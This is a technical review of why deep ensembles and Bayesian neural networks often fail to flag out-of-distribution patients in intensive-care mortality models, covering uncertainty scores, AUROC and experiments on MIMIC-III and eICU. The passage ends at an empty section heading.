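# Out-of-distribution detection failures of deep ensembles and Bayesian methods on clinical data

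## What it means to detect an abnormal patient, and how ensembles and Bayesian networks are supposed to do it

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that an input does not come from the population or recording process that supplied a model's training data. In medicine the input is a patient record, a scan or a recording, and the usual approach is to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction and treat a high value as a warning. Researchers have mostly proposed deep ensembles (several neural networks trained separately on the same task) and Bayesian neural networks (networks with a probability distribution over their weights). Both give several predictions for each patient, and those predictions should vary more when the patient is unlike those in the training data, but on clinical data they often do not.

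A hospital might use a model that estimates, from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay, the chance that the patient will die in hospital. A team trains it on past admissions, tests it on other admissions from the same wards and puts it into use, but later patients may differ from those in the training data. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) gives COVID-19 as an example. The training records of a model built before the outbreak might include nobody with the new combinations of symptoms, so its predictions for those patients deserve less trust. The paper also lists more ordinary causes of such differences, which are probably more common, such as a gradual change in the mix of patients, a new ward protocol or a device that starts to report on a different scale.

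In all these cases the network still returns a probability. If a faulty monitor multiplies the heart rate by a hundred, the network outputs a risk of death that looks like any other. An ordinary classifier has no output for "no basis to judge", so the clinician needs a second number that is high for such patients and low for the rest. Without it, the hospital learns of the problem from patient outcomes, and *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) points out that damage has already been accumulating by then.

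### Abnormal relative to what

In this section, x is everything the model receives about one patient, y is the outcome, and p(x) is the distribution of x in the training population. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same population and recording process as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different population or recording process. Ulmer and colleagues describe this as covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs, where OOD patients come from some q(x) that differs from p(x). Some statisticians also require that the relation between inputs and outcome, p(y|x), stay fixed. Ulmer and colleagues drop that requirement, which seems right for a hospital because a new disease can change both which vital signs appear and what the same vital signs imply for survival.

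The definition depends on where a patient comes from, not on how unusual she looks. A woman from a second hospital is OOD by definition, but her record may be indistinguishable from hundreds in the first hospital's training data. In that case, no method that works from x alone could pick her out. More generally, the overlap between p(x) and q(x) limits how well any detector can perform.

OOD inputs range from near-OOD, which overlap heavily with the training data, to far-OOD, which lie clearly apart from it. Intuition is a poor guide to where a group of patients falls in that range, as two collections of intensive-care records central to experiments in this field show. MIMIC (in the version called MIMIC-III) holds 61,532 intensive-care stays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. eICU holds stays from many hospitals across the United States, from 2014 and 2015. When Ulmer and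 colleagues plotted the two databases in the same feature space, they were almost completely disjoint, although one might expect a second set of American intensive-care patients to be near-OOD for a model trained on the first. Within eICU, patients with planned (elective) admissions differed significantly from the other patients in many features, but were scattered among them when plotted.

OOD detection is easy to confuse with failure detection, which means flagging inputs on which the model's output is wrong, whether or not they are OOD. A model may predict well for patients from a new hospital, and badly for a familiar kind of patient whose condition is ambiguous. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 22 studies from 2016 to 2021 and found that researchers often tested their uncertainty measures by discarding the most uncertain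 predictions and checking whether accuracy on the rest rose. This tests failure detection, and a method can pass it and still be poor at detecting abnormal patients.

### Uncertainty about the outcome and uncertainty about the model

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or overlap in the outcome, and more data would not remove it. For example, two patients arrive with the same age, blood pressure and blood tests, but one dies and the other goes home because of something nobody recorded. Ten thousand more records of the same profile would pin down its death rate, at say 50%, but would not show whether the next such patient will die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little evidence about the right model, so more data would reduce it. If the training set has only two patients with that profile, the true death rate might be 20% or 80%.

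Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, add that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of features, since it reflects factors outside that set. They also divide epistemic uncertainty into two parts. The first arises when the chosen type of model cannot represent the true function, and they treat it as negligible for large neural networks, which can approximate almost any function. The second arises because many functions fit a finite dataset equally well. It is greatest where training data are sparse, so it is the quantity that OOD detection needs.

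A single network does not indicate when a patient differs from its training data. Its final layer converts a raw score, the logit f, into a probability through the function 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and training fits that probability to the noise in the observed outcomes. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates the problem with a simple sketch. If the logit rises steadily across the range of the training data and reaches 2 at the edge, the probability there is 0.88. If the same line continues to 10 beyond the data, the probability rises to 0.99995. This added certainty comes entirely from extending the line, because there are no records in that region to support it.

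If several functions, instead of one line, fit the training records and diverge beyond them, their logits at the distant point might be 10, 1 and −8. The probabilities would then be about 1, 0.73 and 0, with an average near 0.58, so the combined prediction would no longer be falsely certain. These methods all rely on the functions diverging in this way, and nearly all the clinical results depend on whether they actually do.

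### How one patient gets several predictions

The Bayesian version of the idea starts from a prior, a distribution over the network's weights θ before any data, and updates it with the training data D to a posterior p(θ|D), which gives most probability to weights that fit. The prediction for a new patient is an average over all possible weights:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/K) Σₖ p(y | x, θₖ)

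Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of practical size, so the methods below average the predictions from K settings of the weights, as on the right. They differ in how they obtain those settings.

The deep ensemble is the simplest method. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks of the same design, five by default, from different random weights. Each network trains on the full dataset in its own random order. For a new patient, the ensemble averages the networks' predicted probabilities with equal weight. Extra training on slightly perturbed inputs is optional; it helped on some datasets and made little difference on others. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried giving each network its own resampled version of the data, as is common with decision trees. Each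 resample contains only about 63% of the distinct records, and performance got worse. The networks in the standard method therefore differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data.

During training, each ensemble member is penalized for wrong outputs on the training records, so the members' outputs end up close together there. Away from those records there is no such penalty, and each member's outputs depend on its own initialization and training path. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2018) describes the intuition that members come to agree where there were data to learn from and scatter everywhere else. The agreement follows from how training works, but the scatter is not guaranteed, because a plain ensemble has no term in its loss that rewards members for differing.

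Early evidence was encouraging. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on images of handwritten digits and tested it on images of letters, its uncertainty on the letters rose as they added networks. But the networks agreed most on the letter "I", because it looks like a 1. This is a simple example of the near-OOD problem, where an input from a new class resembles the training data.

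Monte Carlo (MC) dropout needs only one network. Dropout is an older method for reducing overfitting. It sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. They run the same patient through the network T times, with a different random set of units zeroed each time, and use the T outputs as the K predictions in the formula above. As with the ensemble, the hope is that these thinned-out networks will agree on patients like those in the training records, which they were all trained to fit, and disagree on other patients, where training does not force them to agree.

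Gal and Ghahramani also gave the procedure a Bayesian interpretation by proving that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximate posterior for a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that places a probability distribution directly on functions. They trained networks on a series of atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements and had them extrapolate well past its end. The network predicted a senseless value with confidence when dropout was off, and a still senseless value with a wide band of uncertainty when it was on. The method is attractive in practice because anyone with an existing dropout network can get uncertainty estimates from it without retraining. In the review by Kurz and colleagues, MC dropout appears in 16 of the 22 studies and ensembles in nine.

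Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted the Bayesian interpretation of MC dropout because practitioners often fix the dropout rate in advance, while a sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data. They found it more natural to regard MC dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights. On the letters, MC dropout gave some confident predictions where the deep ensemble did not.

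A variational Bayesian neural network (BNN) makes the distribution over weights explicit. In the method called Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, introduced, each weight has a learned mean μ and a learned spread σ in place of a single value. To make one prediction the program draws random noise ε from a standard normal distribution, sets each weight to μ + σε, and runs the network. Repeating the draw gives K networks at the price of about twice the parameters of one. Training minimises

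KL[q(θ) ‖ P(θ)] − E[log P(D | θ)]

where q is the learned distribution over weights, P(θ) is the prior, KL measures how far the first lies from the second, and the expectation runs over weights drawn from q. The second term favours weights that fit the data, and the first keeps the distribution close to the prior. A weight that has to take a precise value to fit the training records gets a small σ. A weight that hardly affects the fit can stay as wide as the prior, and if some unfamiliar input later makes that weight matter, the sampled predictions should spread. On a one-dimensional curve this is what Blundell and colleagues saw: where there were no data their intervals widened, while an ordinary network chose one extrapolation and shrank its stated variance to zero. They acknowledged that variational methods are known to underestimate uncertainty, though it did not cause them visible trouble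 in their experiments.

The anchored ensemble of Pearce and colleagues tries to give the plain ensemble the mechanism it lacks. Ordinary regularisation adds a penalty that pulls every weight of every member towards zero, and so towards the same place. In an anchored ensemble each member j first receives its own random set of weights, the anchor, drawn from the prior. Its loss is then

(error on the training data) + (1/N) Σᵢ γᵢ (θⱼᵢ − anchorⱼᵢ)²

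for N training records, where i runs over the weights and γᵢ is larger when the prior for that weight is tighter. If the data determine a weight, they overcome the pull and all members end up near the same value. If the data leave it free, each member stays at its own anchor, and the members differ by as much as the prior allows.

The case of a single weight shows how closely anchoring approximates Bayesian inference. Let the prior variance be 1 and assume, as Pearce and colleagues do for their proofs, that everything is normally distributed. If the true posterior variance is s, the variance across anchored members is s². When the data carry no information about the weight, s = 1 and s² = 1, so the two variances match. When the data carry as much information as the prior, s = 1/2 but s² = 1/4, so the ensemble understates the variance by half. This pattern suits OOD detection, because the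 error vanishes for weights about which the training data carry no information. Real networks satisfy the normality assumption only loosely, so the result is best read as a reason for optimism about anchoring and not as a guarantee.

Ulmer and Cinà treat both ensembles and variational networks as forms of Bayesian averaging, while Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. The label matters little for detecting abnormal patients, because each method produces K probabilities for one patient and the next step is the same for all of them.

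### From several predictions to one score

Let pₖ(c) be the probability that the k-th prediction gives to class c, and p̄(c) the average over all K. The entropy of a set of probabilities, H(p) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), is 0 bits when one class has all the probability. With two classes it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50:50. Four scores recur in the clinical studies:

- Maximum class probability: max p̄(c). Low values count as uncertain, so the score in use is 1 minus this number.
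- Predictive entropy: H(p̄), the entropy of the averaged prediction.
- Standard deviation: √[(1/K) Σₖ (pₖ(1) − p̄(1))²], the spread of the predictions for the positive class, for instance death.
- Mutual information: H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ), the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

The text of both Ulmer et al. and Ulmer and Cinà wrongly describes entropy as highest when the probability is concentrated on a single class, but their formulas for it are standard.

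An ensemble of three members might predict a risk of death of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one patient. The average is 0.5, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. The members' own entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47, which average 0.65. The mutual information is the difference, 0.35 bits. For a second patient, all three members predict 0.5. The average and the predictive entropy are the same as before, but each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. The table adds a third patient for whom every member predicts 0.95.

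| Members' predictions | Average | Maximum class probability | Predictive entropy (bits) | Standard deviation | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

The first patient is meant to be unfamiliar, while the second is familiar but about equally likely to have either outcome. Predictive entropy combines both kinds of uncertainty, so a detector that uses it will flag typical patients with an uncertain prognosis along with the unusual ones. This is a real drawback in intensive care, where many typical patients have an uncertain prognosis. With only two classes, maximum class probability has the same weakness because it ranks patients in the same order as predictive entropy. Mutual information and the standard deviation respond only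 to disagreement between predictions, which makes them the natural candidates for an epistemic score. Both require several predictions and are zero by construction for a single network.

The third patient is the worrying one because if he is OOD and the members still agree, he will look safe on every score in the table. The formulas only summarise the K predictions, so if those predictions don't spread, changing the formula won't recover the missing uncertainty.

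A partial exception is when the probabilities hide differences between ensemble members. Predictions of 0.99 and 0.9999 look nearly identical, but their logits are 4.6 and 9.2. Partly for this reason, Blattmann and colleagues measure the spread of the logits. They also argue that entropy and mutual information describe uncertainty about the outcome more than uncertainty about the prediction.

### Scoring the detector

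To test any of these scores, researchers compute it for a set of ID patients and a set of OOD patients and measure how well it separates the two groups. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a random OOD patient gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID patient, with ties counting as half.

Suppose six patients have these uncertainty scores: OOD 0.9, ID 0.7, OOD 0.6, ID 0.4, ID 0.3, OOD 0.1. There are nine ways to pair an OOD patient with an ID patient. The OOD patient at 0.9 scores above all three ID patients, the one at 0.6 above two of them, and the one at 0.1 above none. The OOD patient therefore scores higher in five of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.56. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5, so this detector is close to useless, even though the patient it ranks highest is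 OOD.

AUROC also measures the clinical prediction, where it compares the predicted risks of patients who died with those of patients who survived. The two AUROCs are independent, so a model can rank patients by risk of death very well and still have a detection AUROC of 0.5.

Values below 0.5 mean that the OOD patients tend to get lower uncertainty than the ordinary ones. Reversing the detector to flag low uncertainty instead would require knowing in advance that the next kind of abnormality will also lower the uncertainty. It would also flag every easy, typical patient, since a working model should give them low uncertainty.

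## Intensive-care mortality models tested on corrupted values, unfamiliar patient groups and another hospital database

In a comparison presented in December 2020, Ulmer and colleagues tested eight mortality models and two density-based detectors on intensive-care records. They corrupted single values, left whole groups of patients out of the training data, and tested models trained on one hospital database on patients from another. Most of the methods failed most of these tests, with some detection AUROCs well below 0.5. The few successes need a close look because some came from a model that could barely predict death.

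### The patients and the models

The task was to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay. Ulmer and colleagues included adults who stayed at least 48 hours and excluded admissions with no early data or with several intensive-care transfers. That left 21,139 stays in MIMIC-III (13.2% ended in death) and 38,072 in eICU (12.5%).

They used only the 14 clinical variables available in both databases, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, blood glucose, blood pH and the Glasgow coma scale (a bedside score of consciousness). Each variable is a series of measurements over time, from which they took seven windows: the whole series, and its first and last 10%, 25% and 50%. For each window they calculated the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of measurements, which gave 588 features per patient (14 variables × 7 windows × 6 statistics).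 They then standardised each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and replaced missing values with the mean. The features do not include age, sex, ethnicity or diagnosis.

The mortality models were a logistic regression, a single feed-forward network, the same network after recalibration, MC dropout, Bayes by Backprop and three ensembles. The plain ensemble follows the standard method, the bootstrapped one trains each member on a different resample of the records, and the anchored one uses the random anchors of Pearce and colleagues. The paper describes recalibration by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant. This brings predicted risks closer to observed rates on average but does not change how patients rank by uncertainty, so it could not have helped detection.

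The two density-based detectors do not use the outcome. Probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA) describes the training patients by the 15 directions in which they vary most and assigns a probability density to each new patient. The autoencoder, a neural network, compresses the 588 features to 15 numbers and reconstructs the features from them. It should reconstruct patients similar to those in the training data well, so its reconstruction error serves as the score.

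The table gives the AUROC for predicting death. The last two columns show results for patients from the database the model was not trained on.

| Model | MIMIC-III | eICU | From MIMIC-III to eICU | From eICU to MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.835 | 0.823 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Single network | 0.847 | 0.842 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Recalibrated network | 0.847 | 0.844 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
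| MC dropout | 0.849 | 0.844 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.628 | 0.611 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.837 | 0.832 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

All of these models except Bayes by Backprop predict mortality reasonably well, with little difference between them. On MIMIC-III, the plain ensemble does no better than a single one of its networks. This may be a sign that its members rank patients in nearly the same way, although equal accuracy does not prove it.

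### A single absurd value

To imitate a broken monitor or a typing error, Ulmer and colleagues picked one feature at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every patient in the test set. They then measured how well each uncertainty score separated the corrupted records from the originals, and repeated this for 100 different features. Because each corrupted record differs from its original in only one feature, a score unaffected by that feature has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A lower AUROC means that the corruption tended to make the model more certain.

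For most methods, detection got worse as the corrupted value became more extreme, and ended far below chance. The choice of uncertainty score made no difference to this pattern, and the results were much the same in both databases. Only PPCA, the autoencoder, the anchored ensemble and Bayes by Backprop did not show this pattern.

A patient with a 13% risk of death has a predictive entropy of 0.56 bits. If the inflated feature dominates the logit and pushes it to 10 or −10, the entropy drops below 0.001 bits. An ensemble does not prevent this when its members have all learned, for example, that a higher respiratory rate means a higher risk, because they all extrapolate in the same direction. In a separate paper, Ulmer and Cinà proved a version of this for networks of this type.

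When a sensor is broken, its reading carries no information about the patient, so a confident prediction from that reading has no basis, even if it follows sensibly from what the model has learned. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020) ran an earlier version of the same test in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*. They raised the case of a model that has learned a linear relation between body temperature and risk. Nobody has a temperature of 100 °C, but such a model could reasonably predict a very high risk for a patient who did.

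A simple range check would catch a temperature of 100 °C without a Bayesian network, and Meijerink and colleagues suggest dealing with such values in preprocessing. Testing the models on them is still informative because it shows how uncertainty changes as patients move steadily away from the training data. If uncertainty falls as a value increases to 10,000 times normal, there is little reason to trust the uncertainty estimate for a strange combination of values that are each within range.

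Mean imputation probably makes the reported failure look slightly milder than it was. A missing value filled with the mean becomes 0 after standardisation, and multiplying it by 10,000 leaves it at 0. If the multiplication came after standardisation, as seems likely, corrupting a blood test's values did not change the data of patients who never had that test. These patients pull the AUROC towards 0.5, whether the method scores above or below it.

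### Patients missing from the training data

New kinds of patients rarely differ from familiar ones in just one extreme value, so Ulmer and colleagues asked medical professionals to help choose patient groups that a ward might plausibly see for the first time. The groups were based on age, sex, ethnicity, admission type and diagnosis. For each group, the researchers removed its members from the training data, trained the models on the remaining patients, and compared the models' uncertainty for the excluded group with that for ordinary test patients.

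This set-up keeps the prediction task the same, which is more realistic than the common practice of testing a digit classifier on pictures of clothes. A mortality model always predicts death or survival, but it will be used on patients who reach those outcomes in ways absent from its training data.

The table shows some of the MIMIC-III groups. Each group's size is relative to the full adult dataset, and the next column gives the share of the 588 features whose average differed significantly (p < 0.01) between the group and the remaining training patients. The mortality AUROC column covers the single network, MC dropout, and the plain and bootstrapped ensembles, whose AUROCs were nearly identical.

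| Group left out of training | Size | Features that differ | Mortality AUROC on the group | Detected as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 15% | 70% | 0.34–0.36 | Yes |
| Elective admissions | 13% | 64% | 0.88 | No; networks did especially badly |
| Emergency and urgent admissions | 87% | 59% | 0.74–0.75 | No; close to guessing |
| Acute or unspecified renal failure | 20% | 57% | 0.78 | No |
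| Black patients | 10% | 51% | 0.84–0.85 | No |
| Thyroid disorders | 8% | 39% | 0.81 | No |
| Men | 55% | 30% | 0.85 | No |

Detection clearly succeeded only for newborns. A warning would have been valuable for this group because the models' mortality AUROC was near 0.35, which means they tended to give newborns who died a lower risk than newborns who survived. But the models were intended for adults, and the date of birth alone would identify every newborn.

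The methods failed on every other group. PPCA and the autoencoder also failed on these groups, but less badly. The eICU results were similarly discouraging, though they did not include a newborn group because too few newborns in that database met the selection criteria.

Several of these failures are less serious than they look. A model that receives neither sex nor ethnicity can detect an unfamiliar sex or ethnicity only through differences in vital signs and blood tests. A network trained on women cannot distinguish a man with an ordinary heart rate and blood pressure from an ordinary female patient. The high mortality AUROC for men also suggests that there was little need for a warning.

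The share of differing features is also a poor measure of how abnormal a group is. Ulmer and colleagues point out that newborns had the highest share in MIMIC-III, but elective admissions (81%) and patients with renal failure (75%) had higher shares in eICU, and no method detected them reliably. The result of the significance test depends on group size as well as the size of the difference. With 6,000 patients in one group and 30,000 in the other, a difference in averages of about 0.04 standard deviations is enough to be significant at p < 0.01. When differences are that small, individual patients from the two groups remain thoroughly mixed, as the elective patients were in the eICU plot.

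### When uncertainty follows the severity of illness

The networks were especially poor at flagging elective admissions, probably because these patients are much less ill. On the same 21,139 MIMIC-III stays, Meijerink and colleagues report that 3.4% of elective patients died, compared with 14.8% of emergency and urgent patients. A risk of 3.4% has an entropy of 0.21 bits, compared with 0.60 bits for a risk of 14.8%. If a network trained only on emergencies correctly predicts a low risk of death for a planned surgical patient, its predictive entropy will be lower for her than for the emergency patients. Accurate mortality predictions then push the detection AUROC below 0.5.

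One might hope that measures of disagreement avoid this problem, since they are meant to leave the ordinary uncertainty of the outcome out. They only do so in part. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, draw attention to a bound on the variance of any set of predicted probabilities p with mean μ:

Var(p) ≤ μ(1 − μ)

The standard deviation across predictions can reach 0.5 when the average predicted risk is 50%, but it cannot exceed 0.14 when the average is 2%, however much the logits disagree. It is therefore biased towards patients with a middling risk, whether or not they are unfamiliar to the model. The proposed remedy is to divide each class's variance by twice its mean probability, Cₖ = Var(pₖ)/(2μₖ). The sum of these terms over the classes approximates the mutual information, and each term has a reasonable upper limit even when the class is rare.

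Toure and Stephens report that this sum gave the highest AUROC in their OOD tests, one of which repeats the newborn experiment on MIMIC-III. In that test, a deep ensemble of five members reached an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.75. This means that in roughly 25 to 30% of comparisons, the ensemble was no more uncertain about a newborn than about an adult intensive-care patient. They also conclude that the method that generates the predictions matters at least as much as the formula that summarises them. This agrees with the 2020 experiments, in which several scores failed on the same model.

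### Emergency admissions

Failing to detect an unfamiliar patient group matters most when the model also predicts that group's outcomes poorly. Ulmer and colleagues found both problems with emergency and urgent admissions in MIMIC-III. Models trained without these patients could barely distinguish them from elective patients by uncertainty, and their mortality AUROC on them was 0.71 to 0.75, compared with about 0.85 for the same kinds of model on the general population. Given one emergency patient who died and one who survived, such a model gives the survivor the higher risk 25–29% of the time, compared with about 15% in the general population. A hospital that trained its model on planned surgery patients and then began admitting emergencies would get these less accurate predictions with little warning.

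This is the most worrying result in the study, but the drop in accuracy has more than one possible cause. Emergency patients make up 87% of the stays. Removing them leaves 2,840 elective stays, of which about 97 ended in death, and only some of those are used for training. A network with 588 inputs trained on fewer than a hundred deaths would probably predict poorly for any patient. Emergency patients may also be harder to rank, even for a model trained on thousands of them. Separating these causes would require testing emergency patients on a model trained on an equally small sample that includes some of them, and Ulmer and colleagues do not report such a test.

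Which explanation is right matters little for detection. Even if a shortage of data fully explains the result, epistemic uncertainty is supposed to reflect such a shortage, and the ensembles and Bayesian approximations missed it.

A few months earlier, Meijerink and colleagues got the opposite result for emergency admissions, which the methods detected more clearly than any other group. Scores for most other groups stayed near 0.5, and elective admissions again fell below it. Uncertainty tended to be higher for the groups on which mortality prediction was worse. They concluded that ensembles are poor at detecting patients who differ from the training data but fairly good at detecting patients for whom the model will predict badly, and that the latter is probably more important.

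The later study removes the best example in defence of ensembles. Both teams worked for Pacmed in Amsterdam and used the same stays, so the disagreement must come from the modelling. Meijerink and colleagues used 17 clinical variables instead of 14, which gave 714 features, and their networks had two hidden layers of 100 units. They also increased the weight of deaths in the training loss until deaths and survivals counted equally, which shifts the model's 50% line and so changes which patients have high entropy. Neither paper tests which of these differences was responsible, but a hospital cannot rely on a signal that appears or vanishes with such choices.

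### Patients from the other database

The last experiment treated all of eICU as OOD for models trained on MIMIC-III, and all of MIMIC-III as OOD for models trained on eICU. On paper this should have been easier than the patient groups, because the two databases hardly overlapped when Ulmer and colleagues plotted them together. PPCA and the autoencoder did best in both directions. Bayes by Backprop and the anchored ensemble also did well in one direction, and the bootstrapped ensemble and MC dropout improved slightly. In the other direction these gains disappeared. (The paper's text and the caption of its figure disagree about which direction was the successful one.)

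Ulmer and colleagues attribute the one-sided success to peculiarities of the training data and to the particular weights the networks happened to learn. That seems fair, because the distance between two datasets is the same in both directions, so a method that responded to distance should show some effect both ways. The effect could be weaker in one direction, since one database may be more varied than the other, but its complete loss is hard to explain by a difference in variety.

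The mortality predictions still transferred very well. Most networks reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the other database, slightly above their results on the database they were trained on. The same model may suit two nearly disjoint sets of patients because much of the separation comes from how the hospitals record data. Of the 588 features, 98 count measurements, and a monitoring system that stores a value every few minutes will produce very different counts from a nurse who charts once an hour. That would separate the databases almost perfectly without changing how low blood pressure relates to the risk of death. The plot may also exaggerate the gap, because it uses t-SNE, which draws similar patients close together but does not preserve the distances between clusters.

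Models do not always transfer this easily. *BEDS-Bench* (2021), a benchmark built on two openly available collections of health records, tested several learning algorithms on several prediction tasks and found that all of them generalised poorly under distribution shift. In the experiment with MIMIC-III and eICU, the lack of warnings would not have harmed the ranking of patients by risk, and whether a detector should flag such a harmless shift is a separate question. But the networks' uncertainty would have looked much the same if the transfer had failed.

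### Why the anchored ensemble and Bayes by Backprop looked better

The two neural methods whose detection stayed above chance on corrupted values also had the lowest mortality AUROCs among the networks, which may not be a coincidence.

An example with a single weight shows how the two facts could be connected. Suppose a feature has been multiplied by 10,000 and enters the logit through one weight. If training has fixed that weight near 1 with a spread of 0.1, every sampled network has a positive weight and a huge positive logit, so they all predict near-certain death and disagreement is zero. If training has barely constrained the weight, leaving it with a mean of 0.1 and a spread of 1, about 54% of the samples are positive and predict certain death, while the other 46% are negative and predict certain survival. The average prediction is then close to 0.5, and the mutual information is close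 to its maximum of 1 bit. The amount of disagreement the corruption produces therefore depends on whether the sampled weights share a sign.

Bayes by Backprop probably seemed good at detecting unfamiliar data mostly because it underfit. Its mortality AUROC was only 0.63 on MIMIC-III and 0.61 on eICU, and it varied considerably between runs. On some of the left-out groups it was worse than guessing, with 0.43 for emergency patients and 0.36 for men. Ulmer and colleagues struggled to make it converge, even after trying 60 hyperparameter settings, compared with 40 for the ordinary network. They suspect that the prior, a mixture of two normal distributions, was too inflexible for so many varied features, and that underfitting explains most of the apparent skill at detection. In an underfit network, the weights remain uncertain, including those that a good mortality model would have determined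 precisely. Its predictions for a corrupted patient then vary between weight samples because training never settled them for any patient.

PPCA and the autoencoder detect out-of-distribution inputs more consistently and with less effort than such a network, so there is little reason to keep one just for detection and use a better model to predict mortality.

In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) tried to fix Bayes by Backprop by building each weight matrix W as the product of two thin matrices, W = ABᵀ, and learning the distributions of the entries of A and B. Many weights then depend on the same few factors, so they vary together instead of independently, and the model has far fewer parameters. They report substantially better OOD detection than with independent weights across their benchmarks, which include MIMIC-III mortality models with 5,357 newborn admissions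 as the OOD group. The poor results of Bayes by Backprop in 2020 therefore reflect one implementation more than variational methods in general. Unfortunately, the newborns reused in this benchmark were the only group that was already detectable.

The anchored ensemble is a more convincing exception. Its mortality AUROC was 0.837 on MIMIC-III and 0.832 on eICU, which is 0.010 and 0.015 below the plain ensemble. Many clinicians would accept that loss for out-of-distribution detection that works. The anchors, which keep the ensemble's members different from one another, plausibly explain its advantage. In a two-dimensional toy example, Ulmer and colleagues found that a single classifier left open regions of low uncertainty far from the data. A plain ensemble narrowed these regions somewhat, and the anchored ensemble narrowed them further.

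However, the same ensemble failed on nearly all the patient groups and in one of the two cross-database tests. Anchors make the ensemble's members disagree when the prediction for an input depends on a weight that the training data determine poorly. Multiplying a feature by 10,000 reliably causes such disagreement, but an emergency patient whose readings all fall within the usual range may cause none.

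### How far these results reach

The networks in the 2020 study were very small, with one hidden layer of 30 units for MIMIC-III and 75 for eICU, sizes chosen by hyperparameter search. Training lasted at most ten epochs. All three ensembles reused the settings found for the single network, so the members of a plain ensemble had the same shape, learning rate and dropout rate. This is standard practice, but a more diverse ensemble was possible. The anchored ensemble's prior scale came from a fixed formula rather than a search. A wider prior might have detected more unfamiliar patients, possibly with a further loss in mortality prediction.

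Network size alone is unlikely to explain this. Meijerink and colleagues' larger networks also became more certain on average when one of 30 randomly chosen features was multiplied by 10 or 1,000. The team tried more flexible models and smaller datasets, but the models always remained confident in some areas far from the training data. The same behaviour appeared on a dataset about bank customers who might close their accounts, so it isn't specific to intensive care.

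The earlier study, by Meijerink and colleagues, gives a more favourable view of density-based detectors. It used a variational autoencoder, which maps each patient to a distribution over compressed descriptions instead of a single one, again with the reconstruction error as the score. The detection AUROC was above 0.5 for every group, and the method did clearly better than the ensembles on sex, ethnicity and admission type. For unfamiliar diseases it was no better than the other methods. This autoencoder compressed patients to 500 dimensions, compared with 15 for the simpler one that Ulmer and colleagues used, so the simpler one's weak results on patient groups should not be taken as the best that such detectors can do.

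Discarding the patients with the highest reconstruction error made mortality prediction slightly worse on the rest. The researchers' explanation is that the autoencoder flags extremely sick patients because they are rare, but their deaths are also the easiest to predict. Discarding the patients about whom the ensemble was most uncertain improved the ranking of the rest by mortality risk, at least when the training loss gave deaths extra weight. On the same patients, the ensemble was therefore better at failure detection, while the autoencoder was better at OOD detection.

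Mean imputation limits every method in both databases. If nobody measured a patient's blood pH, most of the pH features look like those of a patient with average pH. If a new protocol stopped a test altogether, the records would move towards the centre of the training data, where any detector should classify patients as familiar. The features that count measurements may reflect some of the change, but they are a minority.

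The biggest gap in the comparison is the lack of a Gaussian process. Unlike the networks, a Gaussian process with a standard similarity function returns by construction to its prior uncertainty far from the training data, so it would have shown how a Bayesian method with the right behaviour performs on these patients. Ulmer and colleagues tried to include one, but it did not scale to the full data and did not converge to useful solutions on subsets. An exact Gaussian process compares every pair of training patients, which means a matrix of about 219 million entries for the MIMIC-III training set, and the computation needed to solve it grows with the cube of the number of patients.

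## Why a classifier can stay confident however extreme the input becomes

Most of the networks in the intensive-care comparison became more certain as one input value became more extreme. Ulmer and Cinà explained that, far enough from the data, such a network's logit changes linearly with the input. The curve that converts the logit into a probability is flat at both ends, so the prediction stops changing. Once the predictions of all ensemble members stop changing, any uncertainty score calculated from them stops changing too.

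The proof supports a narrower claim than the paper's title, which says that uncertainty estimation with these classifiers "fails at reliable OOD detection". It shows that uncertainty stops changing as the input becomes more extreme. The uncertainty may settle at a high value, which would flag the abnormal patient, or at a low one, which would miss them. With two classes, the outcome depends on whether the members extrapolate in the same direction.

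### How the prediction freezes

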